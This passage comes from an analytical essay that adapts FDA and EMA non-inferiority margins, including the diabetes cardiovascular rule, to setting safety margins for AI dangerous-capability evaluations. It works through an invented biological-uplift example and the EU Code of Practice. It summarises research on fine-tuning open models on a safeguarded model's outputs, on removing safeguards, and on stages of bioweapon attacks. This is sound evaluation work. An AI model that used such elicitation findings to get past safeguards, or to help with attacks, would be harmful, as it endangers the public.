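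FDA therefore switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs. Earlier trials showed that the comparator, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. If the new drug, tenecteplase, kept half of that 0.22 reduction, its risk would be at most 0.89 of the placebo risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives 1.14, the highest acceptable ratio of deaths on tenecteplase to deaths on alteplase. The upper limit for this ratio in the trial was 1.104, and FDA approved the drug. A difference in success rates better reflects how much harm an AI model adds, but the experience with these drugs suggests that a ratio may carry over better from one population to another.

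A drug can fail this test even when an ordinary test would make it look acceptable. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and six placebo-controlled trials showed that it cut their rate of strokes and other clots to 0.36 of the placebo rate, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.53. At the pessimistic end of that interval, going without warfarin would multiply the rate by 1/0.53, so M1 was about 1.9. Halving that effect on a logarithmic scale gave an M2 of 1.38. In the SPORTIF V trial, patients on a newer drug, ximelagatran, had 1.39 times the event rate of patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. Because the interval includes 1, a superiority test would have found no significant difference. But its upper end is above both M2 and M1, so the trial did not even show that ximelagatran was better than a placebo.

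Occasionally nobody can set a margin. By 1993 investigators had compared aspirin with placebo in six large trials of patients who had survived a heart attack. In the largest, slightly more patients died on aspirin (10.9%) than on placebo (9.7%). FDA's pooled estimate of the relative risk of death had an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1 (no effect), so M1 could be zero. FDA concluded that aspirin could not serve as the comparator in a mortality trial. It also refused to exclude the largest trial just because its result differed from the others.

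### Two ways of combining the old trials with the new

Both agencies call the two-step procedure the fixed-margin method. Before the new trial begins, investigators set the margin using the unfavorable end of the 95% interval for the old drug's effect over placebo. They then check whether the 95% interval from the new trial stays within that margin. The alternative, the synthesis method, has no fixed margin. Investigators add the old drug's effect over placebo to the new drug's effect over the old one, and calculate a single interval for the new drug's effect over an imaginary placebo group.

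In the European example the sum is 13 + 5 = 18 points. The standard errors are 1.53 for the earlier trials and 3.06 for the new one. Because the two estimates are independent, the synthesis method combines the errors as the square root of 1.53² + 3.06², which is 3.42, giving a 95% interval of 11.3 to 24.7. The fixed-margin method in effect adds the errors, 1.53 + 3.06 = 4.59, giving an interval of 9.0 to 27.0. The fixed-margin method is more cautious because it allows for both estimates being badly off in the unfavorable direction, which would rarely happen by chance.

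To check that the new drug keeps at least 60% of the old one's benefit, the synthesis method takes the estimated difference between the two drugs and adds only 40% of the old drug's benefit, the share the new drug is allowed to lose. The result is 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2, with an interval from 4.1 to 16.3. The whole interval is above zero, so the new drug passes by this method too.

The choice between the fixed-margin and synthesis methods can change the conclusion. Two trials compared Xeloda, a cancer drug taken as a pill, with the standard intravenous treatment for advanced colorectal cancer. FDA calculated an M1 of 1.09, expressed as a ratio of death rates, from ten earlier studies. In the first trial the ratio was 1.00 with an upper limit of 1.18, which is above M1, so by the fixed-margin method the trial did not show that Xeloda had any effect on survival. By the synthesis method, the same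 data showed that Xeloda kept at least 10% of the older treatment's effect. The second trial's upper limit was just below M1, and the synthesis method showed that Xeloda kept at least 61% of the effect, so only this trial met FDA's target of preserving half.

FDA and EMA draw opposite conclusions about when to use each method. FDA generally wants the fixed margin for testing whether a drug works at all, because the extra caution allows for small failures of constancy, and accepts the synthesis method for checking how much of the effect survives. EMA might accept the synthesis method for testing whether a drug works, if the company justifies it and preserves a fraction of the effect notably above zero. It insists on a fixed margin for deciding how much loss is tolerable, because investigators using the synthesis method specify only a percentage in advance, which leaves doctors and patients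 no amount of loss to judge.

### Asking what loss patients would accept

Preserving a set percentage of a drug's effect may be only a statistical precaution, even if it looks like a judgment about patients. EMA points out that a drug's large effect over placebo does not make a large loss of that effect acceptable. Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients with an infection that only 10% recover from untreated. A margin that preserves half the effect is 35 percentage points, so a new antibiotic could leave up to 35 more people in every hundred uncured and still count as non-inferior. That margin comfortably guarantees that the new drug beats placebo, but hardly any patient would accept that many more treatment failures.

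EMA therefore wants companies to explain what the loss would mean for patients. They can relate the margin to outcomes that patients care about, and point to earlier trials in the same disease where doctors concluded that a difference of a given size did not matter. Where such evidence is sparse, the agency recommends consulting specialists or patient representatives. It also says the margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the least effective treatment that doctors still accept as effective, and smaller than the "minimal clinically important difference", the smallest change that matters to patients.

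A justified margin may be so small that a company cannot recruit enough patients to test it, because halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. The company may then be tempted to choose whatever margin the available patients can support. EMA's draft calls this "not good practice". Under that approach, a company with a smaller budget would end up allowing its patients a larger loss. If no feasible trial could exclude a loss that matters, the company should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate the claim at the expected standard.

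FDA is more accommodating. For trials that count heart attacks, strokes and deaths, it describes preserving 50% of the effect as usual practice. It gives feasibility as one reason, saying that a stricter margin might be clinically reasonable but would usually make the study too large to run. In the ximelagatran case, preserving three quarters of warfarin's effect instead of half would have required observing about four times as many strokes. FDA still does not accept an excessive loss of effect where patients could die or suffer serious harm.

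The agencies also differ on whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. FDA allows one if, for example, the drug causes fewer serious side effects. EMA does not accept assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin at the planning stage. The company first has to show that the drug works and then demonstrate the advantage in the trial, and the regulator weighs the two together afterwards.

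EMA's position does not appear to be final yet. The consultation on its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) ended on 31 May 2026, and in August the guideline's page still listed it as a draft. The new guideline is meant to replace a 2005 one on choosing margins.

### Complaints about M2

Companies and their statisticians have criticized M2 since FDA issued its own draft in 2010. In *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry called the decision about how much effect to preserve "subjective" and often poorly understood. It predicted that different companies would consult different advisers and arrive at different values of M2 for the same comparison. It wanted FDA to drop M2 and require only that a new drug meet M1. FDA did not provide a new definition when it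 finalized the guidance in 2016, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

The federation argued that the same data could show a new drug to be both inferior and non-inferior, if the whole confidence interval lay between no difference and M2. FDA acknowledges that this can happen. But a statistically significant difference can still be smaller than the margin, so the test is sound even if the word "non-inferior" is misleading here.

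EFSPI's complaint about a double standard is stronger. A drug tested against placebo needs only to beat the placebo, but a drug tested against an established drug must also keep a good share of that drug's effect, even if both trials concern the same disease. The federation argued that the requirement should depend on whether patients already have an effective treatment, not on the trial's design. FDA answers that companies use non-inferiority trials mainly where withholding treatment would be unethical, and that in those diseases it would also be wrong to accept the loss of most of the benefit. It cites a 1995 government policy that required a new drug to be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease was life-threatening, could cause irreversible harm or was seriously contagious.

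M2 is subjective, but dropping it would also be a judgment, namely that a drug which keeps only 5% of a life-saving effect is good enough. FDA can reasonably ask a company to explain its judgment before the trial, so that others can dispute it. Once the results are in, FDA will rarely accept a trial that fails to rule out M1, but it is more flexible about M2. If a company planned to rule out a loss of more than 50% of the effect and the trial ruled out only losses above 52%, FDA may still approve the drug.

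Antibiotic trials show what can happen when a convention replaces the explanation for a margin. In 1992, FDA advised companies to set the margin according to the cure rate: 10 percentage points for cure rates of about 90% or more, 15 points for rates in the eighties, and 20 points for rates in the seventies. The scheme kept trials small. Cure rates near 75% vary more by chance than rates near 90%, so with a constant 10-point margin, a trial needs about 190 patients in each group at a 90% cure rate and about 390 at 75%. Widening the margin to 20 points reduces the 390 to about 100.

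But the scheme allowed the widest margins where cure rates were lowest, and a low cure rate may mean that the established drug has little effect. Suppose 75% of patients recover with the drug and 60% would recover without it. The drug's effect is 15 points, so an antibiotic that does nothing could pass with a 20-point margin. FDA abandoned the scheme in the early 2000s, and its 2016 guidance shows why a cure rate alone is not enough to set a margin. If 40% of patients recover untreated and 55% recover with the drug, FDA considers a 15-point margin unreasonable, because a slightly different definition of the disease could account for a difference that small.

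FDA still commonly uses margins of 10 to 15 percentage points for antibiotics, but it now justifies them by the effect of treatment. For pneumonia it had no placebo-controlled trials, so it used hospital records going back to 1929. Between 31% and 82% of untreated patients had died, compared with 5% to 17% of those who received antibacterial drugs. The smallest difference between the groups was 18 points, with a lower limit of 15, and FDA settled on a margin of about 10 points for mortality. The statistical justification is good, although pneumonia care and the bacteria involved have both changed since. The clinical justification is weak. In the series with the best results, about 5% of patients on penicillin or tetracycline died, and a 10-point margin would treat a rise to nearly 15% as tolerable. FDA says the margin is clinically appropriate but gives no argument beyond clinical judgment.

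### A margin for harm: the diabetes rule

All these margins limit how much of a benefit a new drug may lose. Someone who wants to show that a drug does no harm, or that an AI model gives no dangerous help, has no benefit to preserve and so no M1 to start from. The margin then depends entirely on a judgment about how much extra risk is acceptable. EMA makes the same point about safety comparisons, which FDA's 2016 guidance does not cover. Regulators have set some safety margins directly in the units measured, such as the 10-millisecond limit for a drug's effect on heart rhythm. The closest precedent for an AI absence claim is a rule that FDA applied to diabetes drugs from 2008 to 2020.

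Doctors prescribe these drugs to lower blood sugar, but in the 2000s evidence suggested that some of them might damage the heart. A pooled analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used drug, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Companies' own trials were too small to confirm or rule out such risks. For three drugs under review in 2008, FDA (2018) counted 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events in their entire development programs. Most of the patients had a fairly low risk of heart disease, and the trials were short.

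FDA consulted its advisers in July 2008, and most of them thought it reasonable to require an upper bound of between 1.2 and 1.4 on the ratio of risk with the drug to risk without it. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), issued that December, set two bounds. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, no further trial was generally necessary. Companies had to show that a large increase in risk was absent for every new type 2 diabetes drug, including those whose early trials had shown no sign of trouble.

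FDA did not explain in the guidance how it arrived at 1.8 or 1.3, but we can calculate how many events a trial needs to meet each bound. These trials count events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and their precision depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of patients. If the groups are equal in size and the drug has no effect on risk, each group has about half the events. The variance of the logarithm of the risk ratio is then roughly 2/events for each group, or 4/events in total, so its standard error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of events.

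For the upper bound to fall below the margin, the observed log ratio has to be at least 1.96 standard errors below the log of the margin. If the drug is truly harmless, the observed log ratio varies around zero, and it will be below 1.28 standard errors 90% of the time. A trial with a 90% chance of success therefore needs a distance of 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors between zero and the log of the margin. Solving for the number of events gives

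events = 4 (z_α + z_β)² / (ln margin)²,

where z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 1.28. For a margin of 1.8, the logarithm is 0.588 and the answer is about 122 events. For 1.3, the logarithm is 0.262 and the answer is about 611. The table adds the limits of the range that the advisers preferred. Its last two columns come from the same approximation.

| Upper bound to rule out | Events needed | Highest observed ratio that passes | Chance of passing if the drug raises risk by 20% |
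|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 61% |
| 1.4 | 372 | 1.14 | 32% |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 17% |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 1.07 | 2.5% |

Lowering the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 requires five times as many events. One of the resulting trials, SAVOR-TIMI, followed 16,492 patients for a median of 2.1 years and recorded 1,222 events, or about 3.5 per hundred patients each year. At that rate, the 122 events needed for a margin of 1.8 take roughly 3,500 patient-years, and the 611 needed for 1.3 take more than 17,000. Even with equal groups, an older program with 18 events could reliably rule out only a 4.6-fold increase in risk.

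As the last column shows, a drug that raised cardiovascular risk by 20% would have a better than even chance of passing at the looser bound of 1.8, because 122 events are too few to distinguish it reliably from a harmless one. FDA accepted that uncertainty for a limited time and relied on the second trial to reduce it while patients were already taking the drug.

FDA also warned companies not to look at the upper bound alone. A point estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring, it wrote, even if the upper bound was below 1.8. This can happen only in a large trial, with more than 450 events. The confidence interval would then run from about 1.25 to just under 1.8, so the drug would meet the margin even though the data showed that it raised risk by at least a quarter. In the non-inferiority trials for effectiveness, officials can tolerate a small but certain loss because they have already decided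 that a loss of that size is acceptable. But the diabetes bounds were loose enough that a result inside them could still clearly show harm.

By October 2018 companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the rule. None had shown an excess risk of the combined outcome of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and some had shown a reduction. Semaglutide's maker designed SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial, to exclude a ratio of 1.8. The trial was to continue until at least 122 events had occurred, which matches the calculation above, and every patient had completed two years. It found significantly fewer events among patients on the drug. A trial designed to rule out harm can thus show a benefit, although most of the trials that did so were much larger than SUSTAIN-6.

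The trials also revealed harms that the rule did not cover. In SAVOR-TIMI, patients on saxagliptin were more likely to be hospitalized for heart failure, which was not part of the combined outcome. A shorter trial of a related drug, alogliptin, found a rise of similar size that was not significant. Trials of canagliflozin found more amputations. The parts of the combined outcome could also move in different directions. Empagliflozin clearly reduced cardiovascular deaths but may have increased non-fatal strokes. The margin protected patients against a rise in the total, and FDA learned about the other harms because the trials were large enough to reveal them.

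The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020 and replaced it with a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (FDA, 2020). No trial had found an increased risk of heart attacks or strokes caused by blocked arteries. The agency's advisers had also said that it should require trials after approval only for drugs that showed signs of a problem. They wanted attention to heart problems beyond blocked arteries, such as heart failure. *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) reported that the agency no longer recommended that companies "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk".

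The clean record supports that decision, though not conclusively. The eight drugs came from only three classes, and a new class might behave differently. The rule may also have led companies to drop candidates they expected to fail, which would have kept those failures out of the record. But the rule made every company pay for a large trial whatever its early data showed, and eight reassuring results had weakened the case for requiring a ninth trial.

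The draft recommends a minimum amount of experience with the drug instead of a bound on risk. The recommended minimum is 4,000 patient-years of exposure in final-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking the drug for at least a year, 500 for at least two, and 1,200 who are over 65 or have kidney or cardiovascular disease. This ensures that investigators observe the kinds of patients who will take the drug, but it does not limit how much risk could go undetected. Even if patients had events as often as in SAVOR-TIMI, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many in the comparison group would produce about 280 events. That is enough to reliably rule out a ratio of about 1.5, but not 1.3. If a drug raises a specific concern before approval, FDA may still ask the company to collect enough events "to exclude a meaningful degree of risk".

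## Setting a margin for an AI capability

A developer that wants to show its model gives little dangerous help has no M1 from which to derive a margin, just as FDA had none for the diabetes rule. It can still explain its margin more openly than FDA explained 1.8 and 1.3 by starting from the harm it wants to prevent, working towards a number on the scale of its test, and writing down a reason for each step.

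### From a harm to a hazard threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a developer wants to claim that its model gives novices little help with a biological attack. It first defines the harm as an attack by people without specialist training that kills more than 50 people, a figure that appears in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law on advanced AI. Specialists estimate that without the model, the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. After consulting regulators, the developer decides that the model may add at most 2 in 1,000 to that annual chance, for a total of 3 in 1,000.

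Choosing 2 in 1,000 means deciding how much danger other people should have to live with, which no calculation can settle. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to decide how severe a harm society will accept and developers to keep their models within that limit. The California definition gives a number of deaths and a sum of money, but not a tolerable probability.

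The developer then converts the tolerated risk into a capability level, using the expected-harm model from Anterola and colleagues. Suppose novices make about one attempt a year, with a 0.1% chance of success. That chance can rise to 0.3% before the total risk reaches 3 in 1,000, so the hazard threshold is 3-fold uplift. As a formula,

threshold = (baseline risk + tolerated increase) / (baseline risk × growth in attempts) = (1 + 2) / (1 × 1) = 3.

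The last term allows for models that encourage more people to try. If this model led to 50% more attempts, the chance of success could at most double, so the threshold would be 2.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend a similar order of work. They start with the decision that the test will inform, then describe the attacker and the attack, and then choose a capability and a threshold. One of their examples concerns software developers who work at a power plant or similar site and might attack it. These insiders already know the site, so help with scouting it from outside would matter little, but help with moving from one machine to another inside the network could be critical. The paper therefore bases its threshold on that second kind of help. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold while the test is being designed,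 because a dispute then does much less damage than one over a model's results.

AI companies often define capability thresholds without the numbers needed to set a margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a biological weapon. Before anyone can design a test, someone has to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons count. The paper calls this an enormous amount of work.

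### Moving the threshold to a safe task

Testers cannot ethically measure how often novices succeed at a real biological attack, so they use a safe proxy task, such as growing and purifying a harmless microbe. Perhaps 5% of novices could do this with ordinary internet access. If the model multiplies the success rate on both tasks by the same factor, a 3-fold uplift on the real task corresponds to a rise from 5% to 15% on the proxy.

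A margin stated as a difference could not be carried over to the easier task in this way. The real chance of success rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, and no trial of novices on the easier task would detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points. A ratio at least has a meaning on both scales, though the assumption that it is the same on both may be wrong.

A ratio also has a ceiling, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. If 40% of novices can do the proxy task unaided, no model can triple that rate, so every model will appear to fall below the threshold. Testers therefore need a proxy task that few people can complete unaided.

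Many proxies cover only part of an attack, so they should use a lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages, such as choosing an agent, acquiring it, and preparing and delivering it, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. Suppose testers run separate proxies for three stages and apply the 3-fold threshold to each. A model could raise the chance of success 2.9-fold at every stage and pass all three tests while making the whole attack about 24 times as likely to succeed. To keep the overall uplift below 3-fold, the testers could allow only a 1.44-fold increase at each stage, since 1.44 × 1.44 × 1.44 is about 3.

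By the same multiplication, if a model raises the chance of success at the first stage of a biological attack from 30% to 90%, the whole attack becomes three times as likely to succeed, however hard the later stages are. In the invented example, that alone would reach the threshold. Anterola and colleagues suggest, as others often do, that help with the early, mostly informational stages may not add much real risk while the later laboratory and delivery stages remain very hard. They are right that the absolute probability stays small, but the relative increase can still be large.

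Some stages also have several routes. Someone might obtain a pathogen from a sample or a culture collection, or order the DNA to make it. If two routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%. If a model triples the success rate of one route, that chance rises to 37%. Testers who tried only the other route would find no uplift.

The conversion is different when the test is a benchmark rather than a comparison between two groups of people. Irregular, a company that designs such tests, describes a method for tasks graded by difficulty in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and define the model's capability as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that level. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks, 60% of moderate ones, 12% of hard ones and 2% of the hardest. Its capability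 is just past "hard" with a 10% cut-off, but just past "moderate" with a 50% cut-off. Irregular acknowledges that reducing these success rates to one number loses information. The margin on this scale is a step in difficulty, so if the hardest tasks represent the hazard, the developer might have to show that the model fails at the hard ones.

Raman and colleagues suggest a simpler margin for models whose weights anyone will be able to download, with the threshold set halfway to human expert level. This is easy to remember, but they give no reason for choosing half. "Halfway" is also ambiguous. If novices score 20% and experts 80%, it could mean 40% (half the expert score) or 50% (the midpoint between the two groups).

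### Allowing for what the test misses

Barnett and Thiergart objected that testers may never see the best a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers this objection by recommending that decision makers treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. The developer in the example does this by dividing the hazard threshold by an allowance for each way the test might understate the danger.

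It uses 1.3 for elicitation, because outsiders may find better ways to use the model than its testers did, and 1.25 for transfer, because the model may help more with the real task than with the proxy. That leaves a margin of

3 / (1.3 × 1.25) = 1.85.

Suppose the true uplift on the proxy is 1.85. If outsiders improve on this by a factor of 1.3, it becomes 2.4, and if the real task benefits 1.25 times as much as the proxy, it becomes 3, which is the hazard threshold. If 5% of unaided novices succeed, the developer therefore has to rule out a success rate above about 9.2% among novices with the model. A rate of 15% would reach the threshold even without these two adjustments.

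The confidence interval, not the allowances, covers chance variation between trials. Raman and colleagues say that developers may compare either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold, depending on the design. Only the comparison with the upper end supports an absence claim. If the true uplift is exactly at the threshold, the observed average will fall below it about half the time, however many people take part.

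#### Elicitation

Researchers have measured how much outsiders can improve an AI's performance, mostly in cybersecurity, and an allowance of 1.3 is at the low end of what they found. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports a 40% improvement in the performance of AI hacking agents from simple changes that took eight GPU-hours and cost less than $36. The agents largely improved themselves, so an attacker would need little expertise to copy the approach. The researchers think real attackers could go further, for example by giving an agent a web browser or rewriting its instructions after each failure. Unless a developer's own testers have already tried such methods, an allowance of 1.4 looks like a minimum for this kind of task. The gain of up to 59% that Anterola and colleagues cite for a tenfold larger token budget would require an allowance of about 1.6.

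Both figures are for AI agents working alone. A novice using a better-elicited model still has to do the laboratory work, so the gain in human uplift could be smaller.

Outsiders can also improve a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers trained four openly available models on harmless chemistry procedures written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On eight tasks related to chemical weapons, this training closed 24.7% to 38.8% of the gap between each model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on textbooks, or on a model's own outputs, had little effect or made the models worse. Safeguards on the stronger model do not prevent this, because that model never has to answer a dangerous question.

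These percentages are shares of a gap, so the developer cannot use them directly as allowances. If a model scores 40 and the stronger model scores 70, closing 38.8% of the gap raises the score to 51.6, a factor of 1.29. If the model scores 60 instead, closing the same share raises it to only 63.9, a factor of 1.06. The allowance depends on the gap to the best available model, and that gap may grow after release.

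Model size may matter too. The largest gain in the fine-tuning study was for a model with 70 billion parameters and the smallest for one with 8 billion. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examines a related quantity, the difference in a model's dangerous capability before and after its safeguards are removed. This gap widened with size in both model families tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The study covered only two families, and their safeguards were limited, but a developer that measures its allowance on a small model should expect a higher figure for a larger one.

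Sometimes the gain from better elicitation is too large for an allowance to cover. The Naptime project's gain on buffer overflows was 20-fold. Dividing the 3-fold hazard threshold by 20 leaves a margin of 0.15, which a model could meet only by making people much worse at the task. Once the allowances multiply to more than the hazard threshold, the margin falls below 1, and even a model that gives people no help would fail. The developer then cannot show that the capability is absent and has to improve its own elicitation before testing again.

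The Google DeepMind paper treats how much effort testers should make as an open question. It sets the standard at what a motivated attacker would do, but a model's performance can always be improved further. Testers could do more than any attacker is likely to, although the paper says this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort. An allowance for the remaining improvement makes the decision easier, because the developer can stop at a reasonable point. The developer still needs evidence that the testers' elicitation worked, for instance from a positive control.

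#### Transfer

The allowance of 1.25 for transfer has much less support. Errors can also occur in either direction. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates dangerous capability by multiplying how often a model answers dangerous questions by how well it answers harmless ones, and notes that this overstates the danger if models are worse at the dangerous questions.

The developer should worry about proxies that understate the danger, such as a written test that misses help with practical laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues found that most existing biological tests measure the planning stage and parts of the design stage, and that the field has no agreed tests of AI help with preparing or delivering a biological agent. Nobody can say whether a margin of 1.25 is too large or too small for those untested stages.

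Researchers could estimate the allowance by measuring the same model's uplift on two harmless tasks, a simple one and one much closer to the real work. If uplift were 1.6-fold on the simple task and 2-fold on the realistic one, the ratio would be 1.25. They would still have to assume that uplift grows by no more than this ratio between the realistic task and the real one.

#### Improvements after release

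The elicitation allowance covers existing methods that outsiders may use better than the testers. Attackers may also benefit from future methods and tools. The developer in the example makes no allowance for these, because its claim covers one version of the model and lapses before much can change. A longer-lasting claim would need such an allowance.

Developers already keep a similar reserve between tests. According to the Google DeepMind paper, they measure their safety buffers in months or in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it. A model passes if its results suggest that it is still a full buffer away from the capability threshold. To turn a buffer in months into an allowance, the developer needs a rate of improvement. If new tools raised the uplift from a released model by 5% a month, the uplift would be 1.34 times as large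 after six months, and the margin would fall from 1.85 to 1.38.

### Which inputs matter most

A 10% change in the hazard threshold or in any allowance changes the margin by about 10%, so the margin is about equally sensitive to each. The inputs that matter most are therefore those that could be furthest from the truth. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Hazard threshold | Margin |
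|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.85 |
| Baseline risk is 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 12.9 |
| Baseline risk is 1 in 200 | 1.4 | 0.86 |
| Model leads to half as many attempts again | 2 | 1.23 |
| Elicitation allowance is 1.1 | 3 | 2.18 |
| Elicitation allowance is 1.6 | 3 | 1.50 |
| No allowance for transfer | 3 | 2.31 |
| Transfer allowance is 2 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Allowance of 1.34 for six months of improvements | 3 | 1.38 |

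The baseline risk has by far the largest effect. An extra 2 in 1,000 allows a large relative increase if attacks are very rare without the model, and almost none if they are more common. Specialists could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the baseline for attacks with so little history. If the developer stated its tolerance as a ratio from the start, it could set the margin without estimating the baseline, but the amount of harm allowed would then be uncertain. For example, a promise that the model will no more than triple the risk would allow an extra 10 attacks per 1,000 years if the baseline were 5, but only 0.2 if it were 0.1.

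The margin also depends on how the developer applies the allowances. Dividing the whole ratio by 1.3 implies that better elicitation could make even an apparently useless model helpful. If elicitation only increased help that was already there, the developer could divide just the part of the ratio above 1. The excess of 2 would shrink to 2/1.625 = 1.23, leaving a margin of 2.23. Dividing the whole ratio is stricter and seems wiser, because testers with poor tools may see no help from a model that would be useful with better elicitation.

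Multiplying the full allowances for elicitation and transfer is the safer choice, though a developer might also argue that the two are unlikely to be at their worst together, as the synthesis method assumes about the errors in old and new drug trials. On that assumption, the logarithm of the joint allowance is the square root of the sum of the two allowances' squared logarithms. This gives a joint allowance of 1.41 instead of 1.625, and a margin of 2.13. The calculation is reasonable for errors that are equally likely to go either way, but outsiders with time to experiment will usually do better than the testers.

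The last step is to write down the reason for every number before testing begins. For the example, the record might look like this.

| Input | Value | Reason given | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1 in 1,000 per year | Middle estimate from a panel of specialists | Opinion |
| Tolerated increase | 2 in 1,000 per year | Agreed with regulators | None needed, but someone must answer for it |
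| Growth in attempts | None | Panel expects the model to attract few new attackers | Opinion |
| Elicitation | 1.3 | Testers had already used the cheap improvements that outsiders found for earlier models | Measurements, mostly from cybersecurity |
| Transfer | 1.25 | Uplift was a quarter higher on a more realistic harmless task | One comparison |
| Later improvements | 1 | Claim covers one version for a short time | Depends on retesting |

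Developers' published policies seldom go this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's justification of its elicitation methods at 50%. The company listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but it gave no empirical reason to think these were enough and did not link them to what attackers would do.

### The safety margin in the European Code

European rules already require something close to this. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code describes one way to meet them, though companies may show compliance by other means. The European Commission announced the code's final version on 10 July 2025 (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of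 Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Measure 4.1 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached, so the company has to claim that a capability is absent. It must also decide whether the risk is acceptable by "incorporating a safety margin", which has to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas.

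The first area is the source of the risk, since capabilities may improve after the assessment. The second is the assessment, which may under-elicit the model or be of a kind that has been inaccurate in the past. The third is the safeguards, which attackers may get around. The first two areas match the allowances for later improvements and elicitation, and a poor record in past assessments would be a reason for a larger transfer allowance. The example needs no allowance for safeguards because it concerns what the model can do without them. Raman and colleagues recommend assessing models without safeguards for some thresholds because they consider nearly all current safeguards unreliable.

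Measure 7.2 of the Code requires each company to give the EU's AI Office "details of the safety margins incorporated" when it justifies releasing a model, but the Code does not require a numerical margin or set a minimum size or method of calculation. Measure 3.4 allows companies to express their estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate", which cannot be divided by a numerical margin such as 1.3. A company could meet these requirements by stating that its margin is conservative and describing the uncertainties it considered. METR (2025) shortens the requirement to "appropriate safety margins" in an example of a company framework.

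But because the tiers have to be measurable, a company could define one as 3-fold novice uplift and report a margin of 1.85 with its reasons. The AI Office could then ask why the transfer allowance is 1.25, without any change to the Code. EMA already asks drug companies questions like this.

The Code is more specific about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires methods that match both the capabilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Developers report using some of the measures the Code lists, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests. These measures help keep the elicitation allowance small, but they do not determine its size.

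### Margins without a trial record

The FDA could base its margins on placebo trials or hospital records of untreated patients, and later trials showed whether the diabetes drugs it had approved were harmful. There is much less evidence of this kind for dangerous AI capabilities, and the amount varies by type of harm.

Anterola and colleagues use data on existing cybercrime to estimate how much harm a model could add. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about one thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate, so the result depends heavily on which figure is used. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer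 would have to reduce attackers' access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

These results depend heavily on inputs that the authors chose. All the dollar figures are proportional to the $500 billion. For one type of attack, they multiplied the chances of success at each stage and got 8.4%. Varying the chances at just two stages within plausible limits gave results from about 5% to 12%, a wider spread than the 1.3 and 1.25 allowances produce together. The estimates also leave out any benefit to defenders, who can use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

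The authors write that a single completion of The Last Ones would justify stronger safeguards even if the dollar figures changed, so the harm calculation does not set their cyber trigger. This makes the trigger more robust, but it does not come from a tolerated amount of harm.

Sophisticated modern biological attacks have been so rare that Anterola and colleagues treat their historical rate as effectively zero. Nobody can observe how many attempts there are, how often they succeed or how many people they kill, so the estimates have to come from specialists. Anterola and colleagues recommend a Delphi study for each stage of an attack, in which specialists estimate probabilities separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. The panels would include experts on biological weapons and on defense against them. A computer would then draw repeatedly from the range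 of estimates to show how uncertain the overall result is. Better panels would narrow the disagreement, but there are too few attacks to check the result against.

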